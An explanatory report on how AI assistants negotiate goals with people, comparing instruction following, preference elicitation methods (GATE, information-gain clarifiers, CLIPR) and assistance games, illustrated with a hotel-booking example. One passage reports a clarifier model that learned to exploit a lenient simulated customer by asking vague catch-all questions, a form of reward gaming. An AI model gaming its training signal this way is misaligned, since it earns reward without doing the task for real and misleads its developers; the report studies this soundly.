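# Interactive goal negotiation between humans and AI systems, compared with preference elicitation

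## What it means to negotiate a goal with an AI system

In interactive goal negotiation, a person and an AI system decide together what the system should aim at. Either can propose, question or revise a goal, even while the work is under way. Two common alternatives are for the system to act on the most likely meaning of the request as it stands, or to ask the person questions to find out what they already want. These approaches differ mainly in their assumptions about whether the person starts with a finished goal and whether the system should suggest a different one.

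### Goals, preferences and instructions

A travel assistant might receive the request "Book the cheapest hotel for the conference, Monday to Thursday." This sentence is an *instruction*, the words in which a person asks for something. The *goal* behind it is a description of the outcomes the person wants, including the limits they set on how the system does the task. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) borrows a definition of goals from psychology, "mental representations of desired future states", and stresses that small goals serve larger ones. The same request to summarize a report may require one format for a meeting and another for a funding proposal.

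Before software can work with a goal, somebody has to write it down in a form that can be checked. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people and language models shape goals in conversation, represents a goal as a pair, g = (o, R), where o is the desired outcome, such as a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and R is a set of requirements small enough to check one at a time, such as a rest stop after lunch. For the hotel request, o is a booked room, and R contains the dates and something about price. Nobody can tell from the sentence whether R also contains "within walking distance of the venue". This is *underspecification*, which means that the request leaves open something the right result depends on. The dates are underspecified too, since "Monday to Thursday" could mean three nights or four.

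A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. People can firmly prefer one hotel to another without having worked out what they want from the trip, so a system that has learned the ranking may still not know the goal. *Utility* is a number that expresses how much an outcome is worth to the person, which a ranking cannot do. The numbers matter when a system has to act without being sure what the person wants. It can then calculate an action's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result and adding up the products.

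Even when people choose their words with care, their instructions may not match their goals. *Goal Alignment*, a paper on misstated objectives, traces many of them to a mismatch between the behaviour a person expects from a system and the behaviour the system generates for the objective they gave it. A traveller might ask for the "cheapest" hotel, which would be a good enough instruction if the assistant looked only near the venue, as the traveller assumes any assistant would. Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026), in *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed commercial workplace tools and found support for tracking goals but not for articulating them.

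### Bargaining and joint goal-setting

"Negotiation" usually suggests two parties who want different things, and a large body of AI research uses the word that way. In one scenario from *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), an AI system plays a hiring manager and a person plays a candidate who has a job offer. They have to agree on one of five salaries between $100,000 and $120,000, and each salary earns the manager a different number of points. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides negotiation strategies into distributive ones, where a party presses its own interest at the other's expense, and integrative ones, where a party looks for gains on both sides. The integrative tactics it lists include "Elicit-Preference", an attempt to discover what the opponent wants. That literature therefore uses the terms differently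 from this report, treating elicitation as a move within a negotiation.

People also negotiate when they are on the same side. Sidner's *An Artificial Discourse Language for Collaborative Negotiation* (1994) describes negotiation as "the interactive process of attempting to agree on the goals, actions and beliefs" that joint planning requires. Two colleagues who both want a conference trip to go well still have to agree on what would make it go well and how much to spend. In Sidner's artificial language, they would do this by proposing, rejecting, counterproposing and asking for supporting information.

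Goal negotiation with an AI system, in Sidner's sense of negotiation, is an exchange in which both the person and the system may propose or contest changes to the goal before the system acts on it. Their interests need not conflict, but sometimes they do, for instance when a booking assistant earns commission from hotels, and the negotiation then involves some bargaining.

### Where the idea came from

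Goal negotiation with AI systems has its technical roots in research on dialogue. In 1970 Carbonell described a teaching program that drew on a network of facts rather than on passages and expected answers entered in advance by a teacher. Because the program could both ask its own questions and answer the student's, either party could lead, an arrangement Carbonell called mixed-initiative dialogue. In 1990 Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner presented SharedPlans, a formal account of what people must share when they plan together. The original model did not require one participant to intend another's actions, as Grosz and Kraus recall in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). By the end of the 1990s researchers were applying mixed initiative beyond teaching. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Marti Hearst introduced three essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, and described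 a flexible strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time.

Systems differed in how much say the computer had over the goal itself. In dialogues with TRAINS, an early planning assistant, the user kept the initiative on higher goals and the system worked out the details, according to *Mixed initiative*, a reference page from Saarland University. The system could point out when circumstances required a goal to change, but it could not make original suggestions at that level. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, let goals come from either side. Their example is a user who says, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The system can interpret this as a report of a wish, to which "OK" is an adequate reply, or as news of something the user is pursuing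 alone, which calls for "Good luck with that." It can also interpret the sentence as a proposal to adopt the purchase as a joint goal, and it is designed to favour this interpretation because it is an assistant.

Before the system adopts a proposed goal, a separate component, the Task Manager, decides whether the proposal makes sense. If the user asked for a projector at nine in the morning and asks again at five, the system should check whether they want two. Once both sides have committed to the purchase, they need a budget, and the program works down a fixed list. If they have already agreed on a figure, it stops there. Otherwise it reports a figure it has already committed to, proposes one it favours, or checks one it believes the user favours. It uses elicitation, in the form of an open question, only when none of these applies and neither side seems to have a view.

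Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, approached the subject differently. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that alignment research often treats alignment as a static, one-way task of matching the system's objectives to the human's. They also distinguish three targets that researchers tend to conflate: what a person instructs, what the person intends, and what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer. Instructions rarely capture everything people care about, intentions can rest on bad information, and people sometimes prefer things that harm them. Shen and colleagues argue that alignment should run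 in both directions and continue over time, since people's objectives change as they use AI systems. Their proposal is close to what the dialogue researchers had been building, but alignment researchers pay more attention to what happens when the goal is wrong.

### Three questions that separate the approaches

*Instruction following* means acting on the request as given and filling any gaps with the most likely interpretation, without asking. *Preference elicitation* means asking questions or offering choices to discover a preference the system assumes the person already has. Three questions distinguish both from goal negotiation.

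| | Instruction following | Preference elicitation | Goal negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the goal exist before the exchange? | Yes, and the request conveys enough of it | Yes, but the request conveys only part of it | Perhaps only in part, and it may change |
| May the AI system propose changes to it? | No | No; it offers options to learn how the person ranks them | Yes |
| Who has the final say? | The person, through the request, though the system settles what the request leaves open | The person, through their answers | The person, by accepting or rejecting proposals; the system may decline to take part |

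Elicitation and negotiation are easiest to confuse in the middle row, because the system responds to the user in both. An assistant that asks "Does price or distance matter more to you?" is trying to learn the traveller's preferences. If it says "You have a talk at eight on Tuesday, so shall we look for the cheapest room within a ten-minute walk?", it is proposing a new goal, which the traveller can accept, change or reject.

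Real designs can fall between elicitation and negotiation. GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue), from Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed for elicitation. According to the funder's profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025), the agent lists plausible goals, ranks them by likelihood, asks clarifying questions and acts only once its uncertainty has fallen. But the group also saw people revise their goals after learning what the agent could do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those goals existed from the start. The prompts in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) partly allow for this by always keeping a placeholder in the list of candidate goals for "other" goals that nobody has defined yet. Research on constructed preferences, which people form while choosing, gives another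 reason to doubt a plain "yes" in the top row.

The person has the final say in every column, but what that means varies. If a travel assistant fills a gap silently, the traveller may never learn that there was a decision to make. Ferguson and Allen's system can refuse a joint commitment, but refusing to help with a purchase is different from deciding what the user ought to buy. Molinaro and colleagues favour having AI systems surface and revise candidate goals while people shape and endorse the ones that guide the work. Endorsing a goal protects people only to the extent that they understand it.

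### Instruction following as the baseline

Instruction following is the natural baseline because it requires nothing from the person beyond the request. The system reads the request and any available context, chooses the most likely interpretation, fills in the missing details and acts. This is usually the right approach when one interpretation is far more likely than the rest, as with "print this page".

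Conversation logs give some idea of how closely chat systems follow this pattern. Kim and colleagues analysed 638 conversations from five commercial platforms, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to trace each requirement back to the remarks that produced it, a procedure that was more than 90% accurate in hand-checked samples. Depending on the task, the AI systems contributed 11–26% of the goal shaping and did nearly all of the execution. They rarely influenced the overall aim, but their share grew as requirements became more specific, as one would expect if the person sets a direction and the system fills in the rest.

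Autonomous agents had more freedom to act than chat systems but contributed less to setting the goal. In planning tasks, chat systems introduced about 38% of the requirements and agents about 18%; in academic writing, the figures were 33% and 5%. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed, so the size of the gap may differ for current agents.

Training may be part of the explanation. Developers commonly tune chat models on human ratings of single replies. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the hotel request, one that reports a completed booking and one that asks whether price or distance matters more. The question looks like a delay next to a finished job, and any benefit from asking it comes a turn later, which the rater doesn't see. A model tuned on many such ratings learns to guess confidently instead of asking.

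The evidence for this account is indirect. Molinaro and colleagues report that CollabLLM, a training method that estimates rewards over whole simulated conversations, encourages models to clarify what the user intends before responding to an underspecified request. If scoring a longer stretch of conversation leads models to ask more questions, scoring a single reply plausibly leads them to ask fewer. Schmidt Sciences says more bluntly that today's models learn to guess confidently and latch onto one interpretation, but it is describing the problem its own grantee set out to solve.

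### The hotel example

A small numerical case makes the cost of guessing visible. Return to the traveller who wrote, "Book the cheapest hotel for the conference, Monday to Thursday." Suppose the assistant considers two goals. With probability 0.6 the traveller wants to spend as little as possible, and with probability 0.4 they want to be rested and near the venue, and wrote "cheapest" without thinking about distance. There are two hotels, a cheap one far away and a dearer one close by. Their utilities, invented for the illustration, are these:

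| | Traveller wants to spend least (0.6) | Traveller wants to be rested and near (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far hotel | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Near hotel | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

An assistant that takes "cheapest" literally books the far hotel, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The near hotel's expected utility is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0. Following the request literally is therefore the better of the two guesses, and any approach that takes more of the traveller's time needs an expected utility above 6.8 to be worthwhile.

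The margin is small, though. If p is the probability that the traveller wants to spend least, the far hotel is worth 2 + 8p and the near hotel 9 − 5p. The two are equal at p = 7/13, or about 0.54, just below the assistant's estimate of 0.6. If p were 0.52, spending least would still be the more likely goal, but the near hotel would be the better booking, at 6.4 against 6.16. Acting on the most likely goal is a different rule from choosing the action with the highest expected value, but both select the far hotel here.

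Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a real program, LookOut, that used the same arithmetic. LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user had that goal. He then calculated the probability above which acting had a higher expected utility than not acting. When LookOut was less confident, it could also ask the user about their intentions. It could not suggest a goal other than the one it was built to detect. The hotel table has the same limitation, because it does not include "the cheapest room within a ten-minute walk".

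The results behind the average of 6.8 are also uneven. Six in ten travellers get a hotel worth 10, and the other four get one worth 2 when one worth 9 was available. The assistant cannot tell from the request which group a traveller belongs to. A question before booking might settle this, but it would interrupt the traveller.

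## Preference elicitation: asking questions to find an existing goal

A travel assistant that asks questions before booking treats the traveller's preference as a fact it has yet to learn. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for language-model agents as a loop. The agent assigns a probability to each preference the person might have. At every turn, it either asks a question or commits to an action. After each answer, it revises the probabilities and chooses again.

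### The loop, step by step

Let θ be a possible preference and P(θ) the probability the assistant gives it. In the hotel example, θ has two values: "spend as little as possible", with probability 0.6, and "be rested and near", with probability 0.4. If the assistant had to act at once, it would book the far hotel, which has an expected utility of 6.8.

Suppose it first asks, "Does price or distance matter more to you?" and gets an answer y. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability, called the posterior:

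P(θ | y) = P(y | θ) × P(θ) / P(y)

Here P(y | θ) is the chance that someone with preference θ would give answer y, and P(y) is the overall chance that this traveller gives it. A truthful traveller who wants to spend least always says "price", and one who wants to be near never does. The probability that this traveller wants to spend least therefore rises from 0.6 to 1 if the answer is "price" and falls to 0 if it is "distance".

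The assistant has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so it averages over both possibilities. It has a 0.6 probability of hearing "price" and booking the far hotel, worth 10, and a 0.4 probability of hearing "distance" and booking the near one, worth 9. The expected value after asking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is 2.8 more than the 6.8 available without asking. This difference is the question's *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. The assistant should ask if the burden of the interruption on the traveller, measured on the same scale, is less than 2.8. Dong and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The assistant subtracts the burden of each candidate question from its value, asks the question with the largest positive remainder, and acts when no remainder is positive.

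Real answers are less reliable. If travellers of either kind gave the wrong answer one time in five, the answer "price" would raise the probability that the traveller wants to spend least only to 0.86, and "distance" would lower it only to 0.27. The assistant would still book according to the answer, but the expected value would be 8.32 instead of 9.6, and the question would be worth 1.52. If asking reduced the expected value by 2, the question would be worth asking a truthful traveller but not one who errs this often.

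*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this arithmetic to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and credits Rao and Daumé with using it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. Also in 2018, Abbasnejad, Wu and colleagues described a dialogue agent in *What's to know?* that chose the words of its questions partly by how uncertain it was about how useful they would be, and stopped asking once its prediction was confident enough. Language models have since made the quantities easier to estimate. Dong and colleagues prompt a model to assign probabilities to the candidate preferences, predict what a person with each preference would answer, and re-estimate the probabilities after each imagined reply. They allow only questions with a fixed set of answers, because open-ended questions would have endless possible replies.

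### Why an informative question can be useless

Many systems choose questions by how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences, without considering how that information will be used. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), in bits. It is zero when one preference is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer. For the traveller, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a truthful answer to the question about price and distance reduces it to zero.

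Suppose the assistant also thinks the traveller is equally likely to drink tea or coffee, and both hotels provide both. The answer would give it one full bit of information. An assistant that ranked questions by information gain over everything it did not know would ask about hot drinks before distance. But the question's value of information is zero, because the assistant would make the same booking either way.

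A question can reveal something about the relevant preference and still have no value, because no answer would change the decision. For example, asking "Have you been to this city before?" might move the probability that the traveller wants to spend least from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.55, depending on the answer. Both are above 7/13, the threshold below which the near hotel becomes the better booking. The assistant would know more about the traveller but would book the far hotel either way.

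Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built planning tasks in which a solver can check whether a hidden fact changes the best plan. In one, a confectioner's records give the wrong price for glucose syrup. Correcting it cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent would lose nothing by not asking. The four models tested were poor at telling which facts mattered. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that did and 32–41% of similar-sounding ones that did not.

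The same tasks show a weakness in looking only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues' method does. In a ride-scheduling problem, a 25-minute limit on journeys changed the best plan only when the other hidden facts also held. An agent that valued each question separately would assign no value to asking about the limit, and might stop before finding the combination of facts that changed the plan.

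Information gain also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing two guessing games, one with 100 animals, where a right answer was worth 1, and one with 15 diseases, where it was worth 10. An agent that asks questions until it is, say, 90% confident treats both games alike, although a wrong answer forfeits ten times as much in the disease game. Across these games, a flight-recommendation task and an online shopping task, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that chose by value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers call the method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question. They set these values themselves in the experiments, whereas a travel assistant would have to guess how much its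 user minds being asked.

### GATE: letting a language model choose the questions

The loop needs a list of possible preferences to start from. Two may be enough for choosing a hotel, but nobody can list everything a person might like to read. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in October 2023) introduced a framework that needs no such list, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). It prompts a language model to generate the most informative question it can, given the conversation so far. A model then predicts the person's decisions from the whole transcript. GATE doesn't assign explicit probabilities to preferences or calculate the value of a question.

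The researchers compared three kinds of question. The model could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. The main alternative was for people to write a paragraph describing what they wanted. The article task had two further baselines, in which people labelled existing articles that the system had picked either at random or for variety.

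Each method had five minutes with a participant in one of three domains:

- In content recommendation, the system had to predict which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles the person would want to read.
- In moral reasoning, it had to predict in which of 28 situations the person would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.
- In email validation, it had to predict which of 54 strings the person would accept as a well-formed email address.

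Li and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses and recruited 388 participants, roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of method and domain. After the elicitation, participants judged the test cases themselves. The score was the probability the model assigned to each participant's answer, measured as an improvement over no elicitation and averaged over the five minutes so that faster methods scored higher.

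Open-ended questions did significantly better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the moral cases. Much of the advantage was speed. By the end of the five minutes, GATE was generally still ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin. Written descriptions were also not hard to beat for email addresses, because the model did slightly worse with them than with no information about the person. Only the invented examples did significantly better than no elicitation on that task.

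Participants rated the mental demand of each method from 1 to 7. Answering questions was about as demanding as writing a description, or less so, and people generally found judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions the easiest. Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed what people wanted, by comparing the share who said yes to each test case after GATE and after writing a description. They found no difference, which suggests that the model didn't push people in one general direction, but the comparison would have missed individual changes that cancelled out.

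A June 2023 version of GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so the effect sizes are out of date. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. Later work has still built on the approach. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) lists several successors, including STaR-GATE, which trains models to ask questions instead of only prompting them to, and a method that uses Bayesian optimization to choose questions in ordinary language. Li and colleagues had suggested modelling uncertainty explicitly, which *GUIDE* (2026) does by keeping a posterior over preferences alongside a set of rules the person has stated. If the posterior ranks an option highly but the option breaks a rule, the system asks whether the rule is inviolable or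 only a tendency. It might ask the traveller, for example, how strictly to take "cheapest".

### Training an agent to ask by information gain

GATE only asks questions until its time is up, but an agent working through a task has to ask partway through, and only when it needs to. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to ask these questions. They used τ-Bench, a standard test of agents that use software tools, in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers. After each tool call, such as an order lookup, the clarifier reads the history and either asks the customer one question or asks nothing.

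Computing the expected information gain over every goal a customer might have is impractical, so training uses a substitute. During training the researchers know the customer's true goal, G\*, as a written sentence. They measure how probable the model finds that sentence before the question and again after the answer:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G\* | history, question, answer) − log P(G\* | history)]

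Dividing by L, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the sentence, keeps long goals from distorting the reward. Staying silent earns zero. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay the difference with a gift card. Asking her to confirm that she still wants the grey leather pair earns −0.05, because she only repeats herself. Asking how she wants to pay leads her to give the gift card number and earns 0.65.

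The standard simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal when asked a question like "Is there any additional information?", and the clarifier soon learned to exploit this by asking little else. Deng and colleagues had to train it against a stricter customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which also trains models using a form of information gain, similarly limits its simulated user to answering only the one point raised, in under twenty words.

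The clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate across five agent models was 23.6% with no clarifier, 23.0% when a larger untrained model asked the questions, and 27.3% with the trained clarifier. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, compared with 2.6 for the untrained model, and lengthened the average task by only 0.3 steps.

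The gains were uneven across agents and tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained the most from the trained clarifier, reached 39.7% with it and 39.6% with the untrained one, so for that agent training reduced the number of questions without improving the outcome. Most of the overall gain came from the airline tasks, where a single task is worth two percentage points. The researchers also tested the smallest agent, Qwen3-8B, with customers who stated the whole goal in the first message. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 15.4% when the goal was vague and 17.8% when the trained clarifier asked questions about the vague goal. The questions recovered nearly all the success lost to vagueness, but the agent still failed about four tasks in five for other reasons.

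Rewarding information gain works here partly because τ-Bench's goals contain little information that the agent doesn't need. The researchers also removed remarks on the customer's personality before computing the reward. If a goal had mentioned that the customer prefers coffee, a question that revealed this would have earned a reward too.

To show that the reward measures how strongly an answer points to the true goal, Deng and colleagues also assume that the customer's intent is fixed before the clarifier asks, so they set P(G\* | history, question) equal to P(G\* | history). This is reasonable for "How would you like to pay?" but not for a question that negotiates the goal, such as "Shall we look for the cheapest room within a ten-minute walk?", since the traveller may come to want something because the assistant suggested it.

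### CLIPR: turning answers into rules

A clarifier's question helps with only one task, so the system starts from nothing with the next customer or order. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method designed to keep what it learns. CLIPR turns a short conversation into a numbered list of plain-language rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and uses the list in every later decision.

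CLIPR begins with about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which one the person would choose. A language model looks for features that differ between the responses and that the conversation has not settled. If the examples offer iced tea, water and hot coffee, temperature is one such feature. The system asks about these features until the model signals that it has enough information or the question budget runs out, then writes the rules. This partly restores the focus on the decision, since CLIPR asks only about differences between options it may have to choose among.

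The person then accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy in a batch falls well below its running average (by 1.5 standard deviations in the experiments), a component called the critic can examine the failures, ask another question and propose new rules. CLIPR tests the new rules on the decisions it has already made under the current ones, and adopts them only if they do at least as well.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared it with GATE and with CIPHER, which infers preferences from the corrections people make to a system's output. They used three sets of household tasks for robots, four language models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, and a simulated user with fixed preferences. In a second study, 30 people tried all three methods on kitchen scenarios. The figures are the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences. The CIPHER column gives the better of two versions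 for the simulated tests.

| | No preference information | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user: kitchen requests | 50.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 |
| Simulated user: tidying a house | 28.0 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 47.8 |
| Simulated user: fetching objects | 30.8 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 67.1 |
| 30 people: familiar scenarios | – | 69.5 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| 30 people: unfamiliar scenarios | – | 85.3 | 80.5 | 87.3 |

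CLIPR outperformed CIPHER and GATE throughout and needed up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER. Participants also rated it as less effort and less frustrating, and all but one agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. But in the house-tidying task, CLIPR's results varied so much between models that its margin over CIPHER means little, and its advantage over GATE on unfamiliar scenarios was not statistically significant. Those scenarios were supposed to be harder, yet all three methods scored higher on them, so they are a doubtful test of whether rules carry over to new situations.

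The comparison with GATE also doesn't settle whether written rules are better than a raw transcript, although Hyk and Saisubramanian interpret it as showing that they are. They gave GATE extra questions to make the comparison fairer, but CLIPR could also respond to its own mistakes during the test, whereas GATE as designed stops learning once the questions end.

CLIPR explicitly assumes that preferences stay stable while the system is in use. Its revisions are meant to correct elicitation mistakes, and its human study held the preference profile fixed across methods so that changes of mind could not affect the scores. The safeguard against bad rules could also block rules that reflect a changed preference. For example, if a traveller who always took the cheapest room starts to care more about sleep, a rule capturing this would do worse on the earlier bookings, and CLIPR could reject it until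 enough new bookings outweighed them.

### Where elicitation breaks down

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the preferences already on the list, so a preference that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person says. If the traveller really wants the cheapest room within a ten-minute walk and answers "distance", the assistant concludes with certainty that they want to be rested and near, and books the more expensive hotel without looking for a cheap guesthouse next door. Entropy has fallen to zero and the calculated value is 9, so the elicitation has succeeded by its own measures. Reserving some probability for undefined goals, as GOOD does, makes this false certainty less likely, but the assistant still cannot work out the best booking for a goal it has not described.

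GATE does not rely on a list that could be incomplete, but its range depends on which questions the model generates. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, as the questioner, one user mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction and received more than ten further questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

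Answers also depend on the wording of the question. A traveller's answers to "Does price or distance matter more?" and "Would you pay $40 a night more to walk to the venue?" could easily imply different rankings of the two hotels. Bayes' rule can account for this through P(y | θ), the probability of an answer given a preference. An assistant that takes every answer at face value in effect sets that probability to 1 or 0. One of Li and colleagues' participants answered "no" when the system asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and later accepted "user@domain.edu". The researchers treat the first answer as noise, but the two answers are compatible because a period can be allowed without being required. GPT-4 correctly predicted the participant's later judgement, but GPT-4o did not. Some research on constructed preferences suggests that wording can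 affect the preference itself, in which case a better estimate of P(y | θ) would not help.

People may also recognize what they want without being able to say it. Another participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Participants who described their reading tastes in writing first rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the moral cases, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This supports showing people concrete options instead of asking for principles, and may explain why invented examples were the only questions that clearly helped with email addresses.

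People do not always share a relevant fact, even when they know it. Tang and colleagues gave 19 participants notes containing the facts an agent needed. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user without special calibration left it out in only 7% of replies, which suggests that methods tuned on simulated users will overestimate how much information a question elicits from real people.

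Finally, asking too many questions can worsen the result as well as annoy the person. Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions their clarifier could ask and found that success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the decline to irrelevant conversation that distracts the agent. The burden on the person also depends on when the agent asks and what else needs their attention. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks that all depend on one person's attention. In that case, a question about the hotel takes time they could have used to unblock something more urgent. It may be better for the agent to search for the answer itself, or to send the question and do other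 work while it waits.

It could also reserve a refundable room at the far hotel and see whether the traveller objects. The reservation would be both an action and a question. A loop that finishes asking before it acts can't represent this, but assistance games can, because they treat asking and acting as parts of a single policy.

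## Assistance games: acting while unsure of the person's goal

An *assistance game* is a formal model in which a person and an assistant share one reward that only the person knows at the start. The assistant tries to earn as much of that reward as it can while still learning what the reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the form of the model that later designs extend. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour, assuming they behave more or less optimally. In the cooperative version, the person knows the assistant is learning and can act in ways that teach it.

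### The formal model

An assistance game consists of:

- *states*, s, which describe the world, such as which rooms are free and which one the assistant has booked
- *actions* for the person, h, and for the assistant, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after both have acted
- possible *preferences*, θ, one of which is the person's and stays the same throughout
- a *reward*, R(s, h, a; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the preference
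- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each first state and preference
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both players know everything on this list except which θ is the person's, which only the person sees. At each step both observe the state and act, each sees what the other did, and the same reward counts for both. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward:

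J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Because the person and the assistant share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the assistant learns, so the designer doesn't have to reward either behavior separately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's *belief* (the probability it gives to each θ), rather than on the full history. The game therefore reduces to a problem with one decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). POMDPs are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally.

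### Asking, waiting and acting as one decision

In the hotel example, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to "spend as little as possible" and 0.4 to "be rested and near". It can ask a question, reserve a refundable room, book outright or wait. An assistance game treats all four as actions and values each by adding its immediate reward to the expected later reward, which depends on how the traveller responds.

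Suppose that answering a question reduces the traveller's utility, as measured in the table, by 1, and that cancelling and rebooking reduces it by 2. Asking a truthful traveller first has an expected utility of 9.6 − 1 = 8.6. Reserving the far hotel and letting the traveller object has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (9 − 2) = 8.8, which is slightly higher because six travellers in ten would not need to do anything. If cancelling and rebooking reduced utility by 3, the reservation would have an expected utility of 8.4 and the assistant should ask. Waiting can also be the best choice, for instance when the traveller is about to forward a conference programme that shows an eight o'clock talk. The assistant needs no separate rule for when to ask, because the expected utility calculation already includes the value of information.

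Assistants can learn to act while unsure of the person's goal using the reward alone. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant and its simulated partner gained a point for each object they collected from a target class and lost one for any other. In an experiment on whether the assistant would seek out information, the pair averaged 4.7 points per episode, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

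### Assistance compared with reward learning

The main alternative is *reward learning*, in which a system first estimates the person's reward from their behaviour or answers, then optimises the estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with doing this by inverse reinforcement learning. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them. The second is that watching someone do a task efficiently is often a poor way to learn it. A person who wants the robot to take over making coffee would show it where the spare beans are, but they wouldn't do this if they were just making a cup.

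They demonstrate the drawback of this with a small game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. The person makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they act as an expert working alone, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, an assistant that interprets this as near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the assistant's. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and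 0.55), whereas an expert working alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The robot estimated the reward more accurately, and behaved better afterwards, when demonstrations were chosen to teach it than when they were chosen to collect the most reward. A designer should therefore expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they demonstrate optimally.

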